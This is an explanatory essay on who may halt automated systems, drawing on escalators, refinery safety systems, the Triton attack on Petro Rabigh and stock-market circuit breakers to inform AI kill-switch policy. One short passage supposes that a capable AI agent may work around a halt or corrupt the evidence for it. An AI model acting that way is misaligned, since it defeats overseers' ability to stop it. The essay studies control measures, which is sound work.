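# Who Can Stop What: Authority to Halt Among Interacting Automated Systems

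## What it takes to stop an automated system

A halt mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", is any arrangement that detects a condition and stops or disconnects an automated system. Refineries, chemical plants, stock exchanges and electricity grids rely on halt mechanisms, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that American policymakers have recently proposed requiring them for artificial intelligence. Often one automated device stops another without human involvement. Engineers call the operation of an automatic halt mechanism a trip. The holder of a halt is the device, person, firm or public authority that can set it off.

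### The parts of a stop

The red button beside an escalator, which someone might press on seeing a scarf caught in the steps, is one of the simplest halt mechanisms. Technical Safety BC's *Incident Summary #II-1612461-2023* covers a Vancouver station where an electric current holds the escalator's brake open against the pull of a permanent magnet. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, which stops the current and lets the magnet close the brake. The sensor is the person's eyesight, and the decision rule is whatever that person counts as an emergency. The broken circuit and the brake are the means of stopping. The resulting state is a stationary escalator with people on it, which lasts until a reset, the act (and the permission) that lets a stopped system run again.

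Other escalator switches work without a bystander. The *Acceptance Inspection Checklist* (Oregon Elevator Safety Program, 2005), which condenses the American escalator code for inspectors, includes a switch at the comb, the row of teeth where the steps slide under the floor. The switch must cut the power at a horizontal force of no more than 1,780 newtons on either side of the comb, roughly the weight of 180 kilograms. A plate and a fixed force limit replace the bystander's observation and judgment, but the brake still stops the escalator in the same way.

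Even this stop takes time, because the code caps the average deceleration of a descending escalator at 0.91 metres per second squared. A harder stop can throw riders down the steps. At the top permitted speed of half a metre per second, the escalator needs at least about 0.55 seconds and 14 centimetres to stop.

Anyone may stop an escalator, but very few people may start one. The code forbids automatic starting. The start switch must require a key, be within sight of the steps and remain inoperative until someone has reset every device that requires a manual reset. A power cut must not erase the record of which device tripped. TfL's *Escalators and moving walkways*, the rule-book chapter for London Underground staff, requires supervisors to put barriers across both ends, check that the escalator is clear, start it and watch at least one full revolution before the public gets back on.

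None of this guarantees that a stopped escalator is safe. In September 2023, the joint between the Vancouver escalator's gearbox and the shaft that drives its steps had worn out, and the steps ran downhill out of control with riders on them. A bystander pressed the stop button, which stopped the motors and closed the brakes. But the brakes acted on the motors, and the worn joint no longer connected the motors to the steps, so the steps kept moving until the riders got off. About ninety seconds later, sixteen people were on the escalator, which now looked like a staircase, when the steps suddenly ran away again. Ten people fell and two jumped over the handrails. All the brakes relied on the same joint to hold the steps, so its wear caused a common-cause failure, in which one fault, setting or error defeats several supposedly independent devices at once.

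A system's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm once stopped, and that condition is not always "off". The legal scholar Oren Perez gives an example in *The Law of Stop* (2026). On a July night in 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No engine was then running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

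### Wrong stops and missing stops

A halt mechanism can trip when no dangerous condition is present (a spurious trip) or fail to trip when one is (a missed trip). If the mechanism has a single threshold, moving that threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

The comb switch shows why. Suitcase wheels knock against the comb all day, and occasionally a shoe jams in it. Let θ be the force at which the switch cuts the power. The chance of a spurious trip is the chance that a harmless knock exceeds θ, and the chance of a missed trip is the chance that a real entrapment presses with less than θ. Lowering θ makes the switch more sensitive, so spurious trips become more likely and missed trips less likely. No setting eliminates both errors unless every trapped shoe presses harder than every harmless knock.

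In an invented example, there are 100,000 harmless knocks and ten entrapments a year. A stiff setting responds to one of the harmless knocks and seven of the entrapments, so it misses three. A softer setting catches all ten entrapments but also responds to one harmless knock in a thousand, so it jolts riders unnecessarily a hundred times a year. Because dangerous events are rare and harmless ones common, a small loss of precision produces many false stops. Whether catching three more entrapments justifies 99 more false stops depends on how bad each is, and measuring forces more carefully won't settle that.

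Waiting is another way to adjust sensitivity. If an escalator's handrail runs 15 per cent or more out of step with the stairs, the code requires an alarm at once but a stop only after the mismatch has lasted two to six seconds. The delay screens out brief slips, but it also keeps the escalator running for those seconds when the fault is real. London Underground staff follow a similar rule when a main circuit breaker trips for no obvious reason. TfL has them try resetting it and take the escalator out of service if it trips again within a short time, in effect treating the first trip as possibly spurious and the second as real.

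Designers also deliberately accept spurious trips. The Vancouver brake closes when someone presses the button, but also when the power fails. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes the same approach in process plants, where most automatic shutdown equipment goes to the safe state when a component fails or loses power. This makes the equipment prone to interrupting a process that was running normally. Extra sensors that vote on whether to trip can make these interruptions less likely, but they add equipment.

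### When something else depends on the machine

A spurious trip causes fairly little trouble on a lone escalator. But when one escalator carries people up to a small landing and a second carries them onward, stopping only the second leaves the first delivering riders to a landing they can't leave quickly. The American code therefore requires an interlock that stops the first escalator when the second stops. One automated system is right to halt another here, but every spurious trip of the second escalator now stops both.

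Stopping a system disrupts whatever depends on it, and anyone who judges a halt only by what happens to the halted machine will miss that disruption. In Vancouver, the station had no public stairs at that entrance, and the other escalators and a lift were across a multi-level concourse. Stopping the escalator didn't reduce the number of people who wanted to reach the platform, so they crowded at the top and then walked down the broken escalator before staff could bring barriers.

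One remedy is selectivity, which means stopping only the faulty part and leaving the rest running. For AI, Feldgoise and colleagues write that a network intervention might block a single address or cut the connections among many, and a hardware intervention might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. They recommend that whoever orders a halt look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. This requires knowing where the incident comes from, which people may not know in an emergency.

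Selectivity can also apply to timing. On current British trains, Perez explains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver then decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get out. This is sensible, but it can leave passengers unsure whether the alarm has worked. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and perceived little or no response. The alarm had worked as its designers intended, but nobody had told the passengers this, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

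When selectivity fails, the result may be a cascade, in which one trip or failure creates the conditions for the next. The Harvard Electricity Policy Group defines a power-grid cascade as an "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" that spreads beyond an area determined in advance by studies. A cascade can also cross between different kinds of systems. One definition collected in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* includes a disruption in one infrastructure that disrupts a second by causing one of its components to fail. When one of the paired escalators stops, the other stops too, but this is not a cascade under these definitions because an engineer chose in advance where the stopping would end.

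### Capacity and authority

Being able to stop a system is separate from being entitled to stop it, a distinction that the phrase "kill switch" tends to hide. Perez, who also coded some 1,400 AI incidents and surveyed forty AI governance instruments, asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what can be stopped, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects; who may stop it, and over whose objection; what evidence justifies the stop; and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The first question concerns capacity, while the other three concern law and institutions.

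It is easy to confuse knowing that a system should be stopped with having the authority to stop it. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. An ordinary employee who sees a danger still can't halt the plant. Federal workplace inspectors who find an imminent danger can't close the site either, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order.

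For an escalator, the answers to all four questions seem to favour the rider. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports the Boston transit authority as saying that anyone can stop one in an emergency. Yet early on 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at the authority's Davis station and his clothing caught in the machinery. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about twelve people walked past before someone called for help roughly eighteen minutes later. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez adds. A transit employee was the first to press the stop button, after more than twenty minutes, and the man died ten days later. The people who walked past had both the capacity and the authority to stop the escalator, but authority only permitted them to act. It did not oblige them to, or ensure that they thought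 of the button.

The authority then ran a campaign about the emergency stop buttons. Axios (2026) reported that when the same escalator trapped a woman on 31 July, a bystander pressed the button; Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. This one case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since local news had also covered the death widely. Officials in Washington once chose not to publicise their escalator buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A conspicuous button gets more presses, both warranted and unwarranted, so publicity does for a human holder roughly what θ does for the comb switch.

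The last of Perez's four types of stop concerns AI agents, which are AI models that are connected to tools and accounts and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent's developer can withdraw the model, the firm using it can close the agent's accounts, and a cloud company can shut down the machines it runs on. But each can stop only its own part, and anything the agent has already started elsewhere continues.

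| Type and example | What stopping involves | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: escalator | One press, generally safe | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Anyone's |
| Sequenced: process plant | Steps in a set order; an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds fixed in advance | Certified experts and officials |
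| Networked: railway | Alarms, brakes and signals that staff must coordinate | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can act | Triggers that rule books set for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
| Distributed: AI agents | Partial halts at several points | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Largely the regulated firm's own judgement | Split among developer, deployer and user |

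The types do not form a strict ranking; a railway and a chemical plant are hard to stop for different reasons. Perez sets AI apart because a capable agent may work around the halt or corrupt the evidence for it, whereas a train is hard to stop only because of its momentum. His practical answer is to intervene where ordinary software executes the model's output, since the output does nothing until then. Revoking a credential or cutting a connection at that point works whatever the model produces, provided that somebody controls the point and knows to use it.

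### Four kinds of holder

The first kind of holder is the device itself, like the switch at the comb. It acts quickly and without needing anyone's approval. Someone exercised authority over it earlier by choosing the threshold, probably without any particular emergency in mind.

The owner comes next, along with the owner's staff and anyone else the owner allows to stop the system, such as a passer-by who can reach a stop button. Owners usually know their system best, but they also lose money while it is idle. Perez observes that a party that profits from continued operation may have little incentive to interrupt it.

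The operator of shared infrastructure can stop a system without owning it. An electricity company can stop an escalator by cutting power to the station, but this also shuts off the lights and everything else on that supply. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a given switch the "intervention owner", and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Such an operator may see only the traffic or load passing through its own part of the infrastructure.

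Governments seldom control a machine directly and mostly order others to act. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model on 13 March 2019, two days after China had done so and before investigators had established a cause. The order took effect immediately, but it let aircraft already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing, because an airliner has to be on the ground to stop safely. It set no date for the fleet's return. The agency lifted the grounding in November 2020 with a directive listing the corrective action each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

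## Safety systems that override a plant's controls

Refineries and chemical plants usually give the power to halt to a second automatic system, separate from the one that runs the process. In a storage tank, for example, an ordinary control system reads the liquid level and adjusts a valve to keep the tank filling at the right rate. If the valve sticks open or the sensor reads low, the tank keeps filling, and the control system can't correct the error because one of its own parts has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lectures from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore give the tank a second level sensor, a second controller and a shutdown valve. When the level passes a fixed limit, this second system closes the shutdown valve, whatever the control system is doing.

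Engineers call the second set a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that compares the readings with their limits) and final elements, which are usually valves. The system can override the plant's controls because its shutdown valve is on the same pipe as the control valve. Closing either valve stops the flow, so opening the control valve can't restore it while the shutdown valve is closed.

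Two International Electrotechnical Commission standards cover these systems. IEC 61508 deals with electrical and programmable safety equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Both require engineers to judge the whole function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, because even a perfect sensor is no use if the valve has seized. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) make judging the whole function a core principle of PDS, a Norwegian method for calculating reliability.

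According to Perez, most plants use electricity or compressed air to hold the shutdown valve open against a spring, though IEC 61511 does not require this design. A cut cable therefore closes the valve, just as a high level does. The automatic shutdown is one of several protective layers. An operator who responds to an alarm may fix the problem before the level reaches the trip limit, and relief valves and physical containment remain if the shutdown fails.

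### Who may trip, bypass and reset

Like the distance relays that protect power lines, a safety controller acts on its own measurements, and nobody has to approve an automatic trip. People can also trip the plant. Unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise, IEC 61511 calls for a manual control, such as a push button, that operates the valves without going through the logic solver. By default, the standard also calls for the process to stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets the system.

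A bypass deliberately disables a halt mechanism. Plants need bypasses because a trip that stops a pump on low flow would otherwise prevent the pump from starting, since there is no flow until it runs. Technicians also need them to test sensors without shutting down the plant. Under IEC 61511, plants must protect bypass switches with keys or passwords, and a process may keep running with a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found other measures that make up for the loss.

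In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, two devices protect a plant, and either can shut it down alone. Each develops a hidden dangerous fault about once in a million hours, and technicians test both once a year. Hidden faults leave the plant unprotected for about 0.003 per cent of the time. If a repair takes a month and the plant keeps producing with both devices bypassed, it is unprotected for about another 0.15 per cent of the time, nearly sixty times as much. If technicians bypass only the faulty device, the addition is below 0.004 per cent. The person who approves the bypass can therefore affect the risk more than the engineer who chose the hardware. A guideline from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF accordingly covers a safety system's whole operating life and lists who is responsible for each follow-up task.

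The authority of plant workers became a legal question in California after 6 August 2012, when a leaking pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery ruptured and the escaping material caught fire. Workers had spent part of that afternoon dealing with the leak while the unit kept running. A state working group then reported on refinery safety. Its recommendations led to the refinery rule that took effect on 1 October 2017, according to CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017).

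Under the rule in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend a shutdown or refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The qualified operator in charge may order a shutdown. A qualified operator is one whom the employer has designated and who has demonstrated, through a set training programme, the ability to do the job safely.

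The stop-work clause does not require the operator to follow a recommendation. But the employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, so a recommendation is on record even if the operator rejects it. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer in writing within thirty days. Federal law offers less to an employee who sees a danger. As Perez explains, it assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators and leaves other workers the right to refuse dangerous work, which protects those who refuse but doesn't stop the unit.

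California also requires written procedures that set out when an emergency shutdown is necessary, who does what during it and how to restart. These provisions may change. After the Western States Petroleum Association sued, the California Department of Industrial Relations proposed amendments to clarify the rule's language and held a hearing on 15 January 2026. SB 966, a bill before the California Legislature, would require employers to put the same three authorities into effect by 1 April 2027.

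The refinery rule also covers equipment. Where a refinery relies on several protective layers, each must be independent of the event that starts the trouble, and the failure of one must not affect any other. This independence is hard to achieve even among side-by-side sensors.

### One sensor, two or three

A plant can install several sensors instead of one and have the logic solver combine their signals by voting. In one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting, either of two sensors can trip the plant alone. In two-out-of-two (2oo2) voting, both must signal a trip, and in two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, any two of the three must. An arrangement with a single sensor is called 1oo1.

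Missed trips come mainly from dangerous undetected failures, which leave a sensor unable to signal without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. Suppose these failures occur at a rate λ, and technicians test all the sensors together at intervals of τ and repair any failures they find. As long as λt is small, the chance that a sensor has failed by time t after a test is close to λt. This chance rises linearly from zero to λτ, so its average over the interval, called the average probability of failure on demand, is λτ/2. With a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), λτ is 0.0175 and the average is 0.0088. If an emergency occurred at a random moment, the sensor would already have failed in about one in 114 cases.

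A 1oo2 pair misses the emergency only if both sensors have failed, which has probability (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is τ²/3, so the pair's average probability of missing the emergency is (λτ)²/3. A 2oo2 pair misses it if either sensor has failed, which doubles the single-sensor average to λτ. A 2oo3 group misses it once two sensors have failed. Each of the three possible pairs contributes (λτ)²/3, for a total of (λτ)².

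For spurious trips, let s be each sensor's rate of safe failures, in which it signals danger when there is none (here 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), and let r be the repair time (here eight hours). A lone sensor trips the plant at rate s, or about once in 23 years. Either sensor in a 1oo2 pair can trip it, so the rate is 2s. A 2oo2 pair trips it only if the second sensor also fails this way before the first is repaired. First failures occur at rate 2s, and the chance of a second within the repair time is about sr, so the trip rate is about 2s²r. In a 2oo3 group, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the other two can fail second, so the rate is about 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r.

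These formulas assume that sensors fail independently. Real sensors share a manufacturer, a climate and a maintenance crew, so one cause can make several fail together. The usual correction assumes that a fraction β of all failures affects the whole group at once. This is equivalent to adding one component whose failure alone makes the group fail, and it adds βλτ/2 to the probability of a missed trip and βs to the rate of spurious trips. The table uses a β of 5 per cent.

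| Voting | Missed trip, independent failures only | Missed trip, with common cause | Spurious trips a year, independent failures only | Spurious trips a year, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | s = 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2s = 0.088 | 0.090 |
| 2oo2 | λτ = 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 2s²r = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
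| 2oo3 | (λτ)² = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6s²r = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |

A stricter count, which subtracts the shared failures from the independent ones before adding them back, changes every figure by less than 5 per cent.

With two sensors, a plant can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Compared with a single sensor, 1oo2 cuts missed trips by a factor of sixteen but about doubles spurious ones, while 2oo2 does roughly the reverse. With a third sensor, 2oo3 reduces both errors, which moving the threshold of an escalator's comb switch could not do. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* explains this with a general rule. If k of n sensors must respond for a real trip, then n − k + 1 must not respond falsely if a spurious trip is to be prevented, and for 2oo3 both numbers are two.

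### Common cause sets the floor

Common-cause failures raise the 2oo3 group's spurious trip rate from about once in 95,000 years to about once in 460 years. Measures that address only independent failures would barely change the total. If technicians repaired a false signal in one hour instead of eight, the rate from independent failures would fall to an eighth, but the total would still be 2.2 × 10⁻³ trips a year.

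The probability of a missed trip also has a lower limit, βλτ/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Adding a third sensor to the 1oo2 pair, so that any one of three can trip the plant, lowers the probability from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. A fourth sensor would gain almost nothing. Lowering it further requires reducing λ, testing more often or making the sensors less alike.

Methods give different values for the floor. For spurious trips of a 2oo3 group, Lundteigen and Rausand use βs, while the PDS method doubles it, which would put the example at 4.4 × 10⁻³ a year, or once in about 230 years. Shared failures are still the dominant term in both methods. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) also separates three events that people tend to lump together. In a spurious operation, one component acts without cause. In a spurious trip, the safety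 function does so, and in a spurious shutdown, the process stops. Voting works by keeping a spurious operation from becoming a spurious trip.

Requiring several sensors to agree before a shutdown can't do much about false alarms that affect all of them at once. Reflected sunlight can set off a flame detector, and so can a welder's torch, whose flame is real but doesn't call for a shutdown. Either one may well set off several detectors aimed at the same spot.

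Voting sensors also don't help much when a single valve has to act on their output. If that valve has the same failure rates as one sensor in the example, it misses 8.8 × 10⁻³ of emergencies, while the 2oo3 sensors miss 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. Leaving the logic solver aside, the valve accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. Adding a second valve on the same pipe fixes this, but a spurious closure of either valve then stops the flow.

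The actual value of β therefore matters more than most of the other inputs. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the installations. Among 1,120 shutdown valves they found 279 dangerous undetected failures, 68 of which belonged to common-cause events. They suggest a β of 12 per cent for these valves, compared with 5 per cent in the industry's data handbook. For process transmitters, the instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they suggest 15 per cent instead of 6. Across all the equipment groups, their values range from 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the handbook.

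Using 15 per cent in the example raises the probability of a missed trip from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for 1oo2, and from 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻³ for 2oo3. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by this probability, in tenfold bands called safety integrity levels. Both arrangements would drop from level 3 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³) to level 2, even though the equipment is unchanged.

These field data are limited because the installations varied a great deal, and some had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues counted dangerous failures, so their values don't set the floor for spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck actuator can stop several valves from closing but can't make them close early, and the two errors may need different values of β. The PDS handbook treats results of this kind as a basis for comparing designs. It warns that uncritical calculation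 can produce very good but highly unrealistic figures, and once in 95,000 years is such a figure.

Spurious trips also do harm that the formulas leave out. Lundteigen and Rausand list false alarms among the effects of spurious trips, because people who have seen many false alarms lose confidence in the safety system. People can also misread a real alarm when it has a familiar, harmless explanation. Alarms began to signal high pressure inside a manufacturing building at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, at 2.51 on a morning in November 2014. Federal investigators, whose report Perez quotes, found that the operators blamed condensate collecting in the vent pipes, a common, long-standing problem, and believed the condensate was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The alarms had worked, but this layer of protection depended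 on action by people who had seen high pressure before.

### Stopping in the right order

The calculations so far treat every unnecessary trip as a nuisance. IEC 61508 similarly classes a spurious activation as a "safe failure" because it normally brings the equipment to its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand point to dangerous exceptions, such as an airbag that inflates on an open road. Another is a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water. Material then keeps entering the separator but cannot leave.

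An abrupt stop can also remove whatever was keeping the process under control. In a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, for example, a pump may circulate coolant to carry the heat away. Cutting all the power stops the feed but also stops the pump, and the material already in the vessel keeps reacting and heating. A safer shutdown, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, closes the feed first and keeps the coolant moving until the reaction has died down. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button because stopping it takes only one step. The need for a sequence explains why California lets any refinery employee recommend a stop but allows only someone with training to order it.

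IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterward, which suits a machine that must hold something in place. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The choice between them depends on what the machine does when it loses power. For example, a lifting magnet drops its load, while a motor coasts to rest.

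When an American court orders a plant to stop because of an imminent danger, federal workplace-safety law requires the order to let the operation cease "in a safe and orderly manner", so it may not bar the people needed to shut the plant down. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own stop order, for up to sixty days, where going to court isn't practicable. In Europe, the Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents goes further and requires governments to prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. All of these authorities depend on the plant's qualified operators to shut it down.

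Restarting a plant is also hazardous. Temperatures and pressures pass through ranges that the plant normally avoids, and some trips may be bypassed. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the stop itself stresses components. A spurious trip can therefore lead to an accident hours later, which gives staff a safety reason to dislike such trips, in addition to the lost production.

### The attack on the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh

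In the summer of 2017, two unexplained shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea, exposed an attack on its safety system. The complex used Triconex safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. On 2 June, one of them shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested it on site and took it to their laboratory but found nothing terribly unusual, E&E News reported. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after seven days.

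At 7.43 pm on 4 August it tripped again, this time through six controllers. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. An investigation after this trip finally found malware, later named Triton, that intruders had put on the safety controllers. The intruders had been inside the company's network since at least May.

An American indictment alleges that the attackers aimed to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges against one of the accused, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. It alleges that the group could have used the malware to damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby. No court has tested these allegations, but a disabled safety system is dangerous whoever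 disabled it. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation for the Saudi state oil company according to E&E News's sources, spoke of possible explosions and a possible release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

The refinery tripped because the attack went wrong. A safety controller of this type runs its program on redundant processors and checks that the copies agree. On 4 August the check failed, and the controllers shut the plant down, as they were designed to do when a processor is faulty. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) gives the same explanation. By Lundteigen and Rausand's definition this was a spurious trip, since neither pressure nor temperature had passed a limit. But the plant had lost some of its protection, and the trip was the only sign of that loss.

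The June trip had also been a sign of the intrusion. The engineers treated it as probably spurious, as most such trips probably are, and their tests supported that reading. They were looking for a worn part or a bad circuit, so they had little reason to ask whether somebody had altered the program. But the restart gave the intruders two more months of access.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that the August outage lasted ten days and led to about $938,000 in lost revenue. That looks low for a complete shutdown, since the company's sales were more than $9 billion a year, or roughly $25 million a day. E&E News describes only part of the complex going offline, which might explain some of the difference. If the safety system had failed to shut the plant down during a gas release, that could have cost far more than the outage.

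Restarting the refinery in August required checking the process and deciding whether to trust the controllers. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, owned 37.5 per cent of Petro Rabigh and sent a team, although it wasn't responsible for the plant's security. Its specialists could not remove the intruders, so Petro Rabigh hired an outside security firm. Petro Rabigh announced on 14 August that it had resolved the outage, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November.

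The voting arithmetic does not protect against an intruder of this kind. Six controllers of the same make, all within the intruder's reach, can fail together for a reason that would not appear in any maintenance record, and β as engineers estimate it covers only accidental failures. The separation between the control system and the safety system also failed, because the intruders reached both from the office network. While they had access, they were holders of the halt in this report's terms, because they could trip the plant or prevent a trip, but they had no authority to do either.

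According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only those controllers whose front-panel key switch someone had left in "program" mode. Whoever turns that key has authority over the whole safety function, because its position determines whether the limits and logic that engineers set in advance can be changed. A key left in the wrong position is easy to forget, since the controller still protects the plant normally until somebody reaches it. Schneider Electric afterwards advised its customers not to leave the key in "program" mode when nobody was configuring the controller, as reported in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*. The later American indictment contradicts that article's headline.

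## Exchanges that halt trading for everyone

When American exchanges halt trading, thousands of firms they don't own, and those firms' trading programs, have to stop buying and selling, whereas the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh could stop only that company's plant. Brokers must keep separate controls over their own programs, but an exchange's halt applies whether or not any program is at fault. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all stocks after a steep fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rules can stop trading in a single stock if its price moves too far within a few minutes.

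A falling share price may simply reflect bad news, whereas a tank that fills past its limit is always dangerous. The danger in a market is a loss of liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers. When buyers withdraw while sellers keep selling, ordinary orders execute at absurd prices. Both halts respond to prices, which are only a rough guide to liquidity, so they can interrupt an orderly fall or fail to stop a disorderly one.

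### Halting the whole market

The circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous trading day. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) halts trading for fifteen minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3.25 pm, thirty-five minutes before the close. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) ends trading for the day.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the index can trigger a halt without anyone having to approve any of the steps. S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, supplies a new index value every second. A securities information processor, a central service that gathers prices from all the exchanges, compares each value with the three levels and broadcasts a message when the index crosses one. Each stock's primary listing exchange then sends a halt message for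 that stock, and the other exchanges that trade it must stop too.

After fifteen minutes, the listing exchange holds a reopening auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. The other exchanges wait until that auction has reopened the stock.

The thresholds have changed several times. American exchanges set up the first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 companies, fell 22.6 per cent in a day. The thresholds were set in points instead of percentages. Trading halted for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12 per cent at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400 points, or 19 per cent. By early 1997 the Dow had roughly tripled, so the same point falls were much smaller in percentage terms.

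The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points that January, but on 27 October a fall of only 4.54 per cent halted trading. The market reopened thirty minutes later, dropped another 200 points and closed for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, found that the Dow had fallen as far on eleven earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of the liquidity problems that would have justified a halt.

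In 1998 the exchanges switched to halting trading after falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. These thresholds did not halt trading in the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its lowest and rebounded within minutes. A slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading either, because the 10 per cent threshold did not apply after 2.30 pm and the sharpest part of the crash began just after that. The present thresholds and the later cut-off of 3.25 pm date from the rules that followed in 2012.

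### Halting one stock

SEC staff also worked with the exchanges on a halt for individual stocks. According to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the exchanges first ran a pilot that paused trading in a stock during extraordinary volatility, then replaced it with price bands meant to prevent trades at extreme prices.

The LULD Plan sets the bands around a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the past five minutes. For a stock priced above $3 in Tier 1, which includes the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, the bands are 5 per cent above and below that price. If such a stock has averaged $100, exchanges must prevent trades below $95 or above $105. The information processors change the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. Because the bands follow the price,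 a stock can lose a third of its value over a day without a halt if it falls slowly enough.

Suppose somebody now sells a large block of the $100 stock. The price slides until sellers are offering shares at $95 and nobody is bidding that much. The lowest offer then equals the lower band, which puts the stock in a limit state. If buyers take all the shares offered at $95 or the sellers cancel their offers within fifteen seconds, ordinary trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, during which no exchange may trade the stock.

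The pause ends with an auction that uses the $95 band as its reference price. The lower limit on the auction price, called a collar, starts 5 per cent below that, at $90.25, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. If the orders would match only at $88, NYSE extends the pause by five minutes. Once ten minutes have passed since the pause began, the auction can take place as soon as its price falls within the collars. If the auction price is $93, the stock reopens with new bands at $88.35 and $97.65.

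Bands vary with the stock and the time of day. Shares of most smaller companies are in Tier 2, where the bands are 10 per cent for stocks above $3. Bands for Tier 1 stocks double in the last twenty-five minutes of trading, so at 3.40 pm the $100 stock could trade from $90 to $110.

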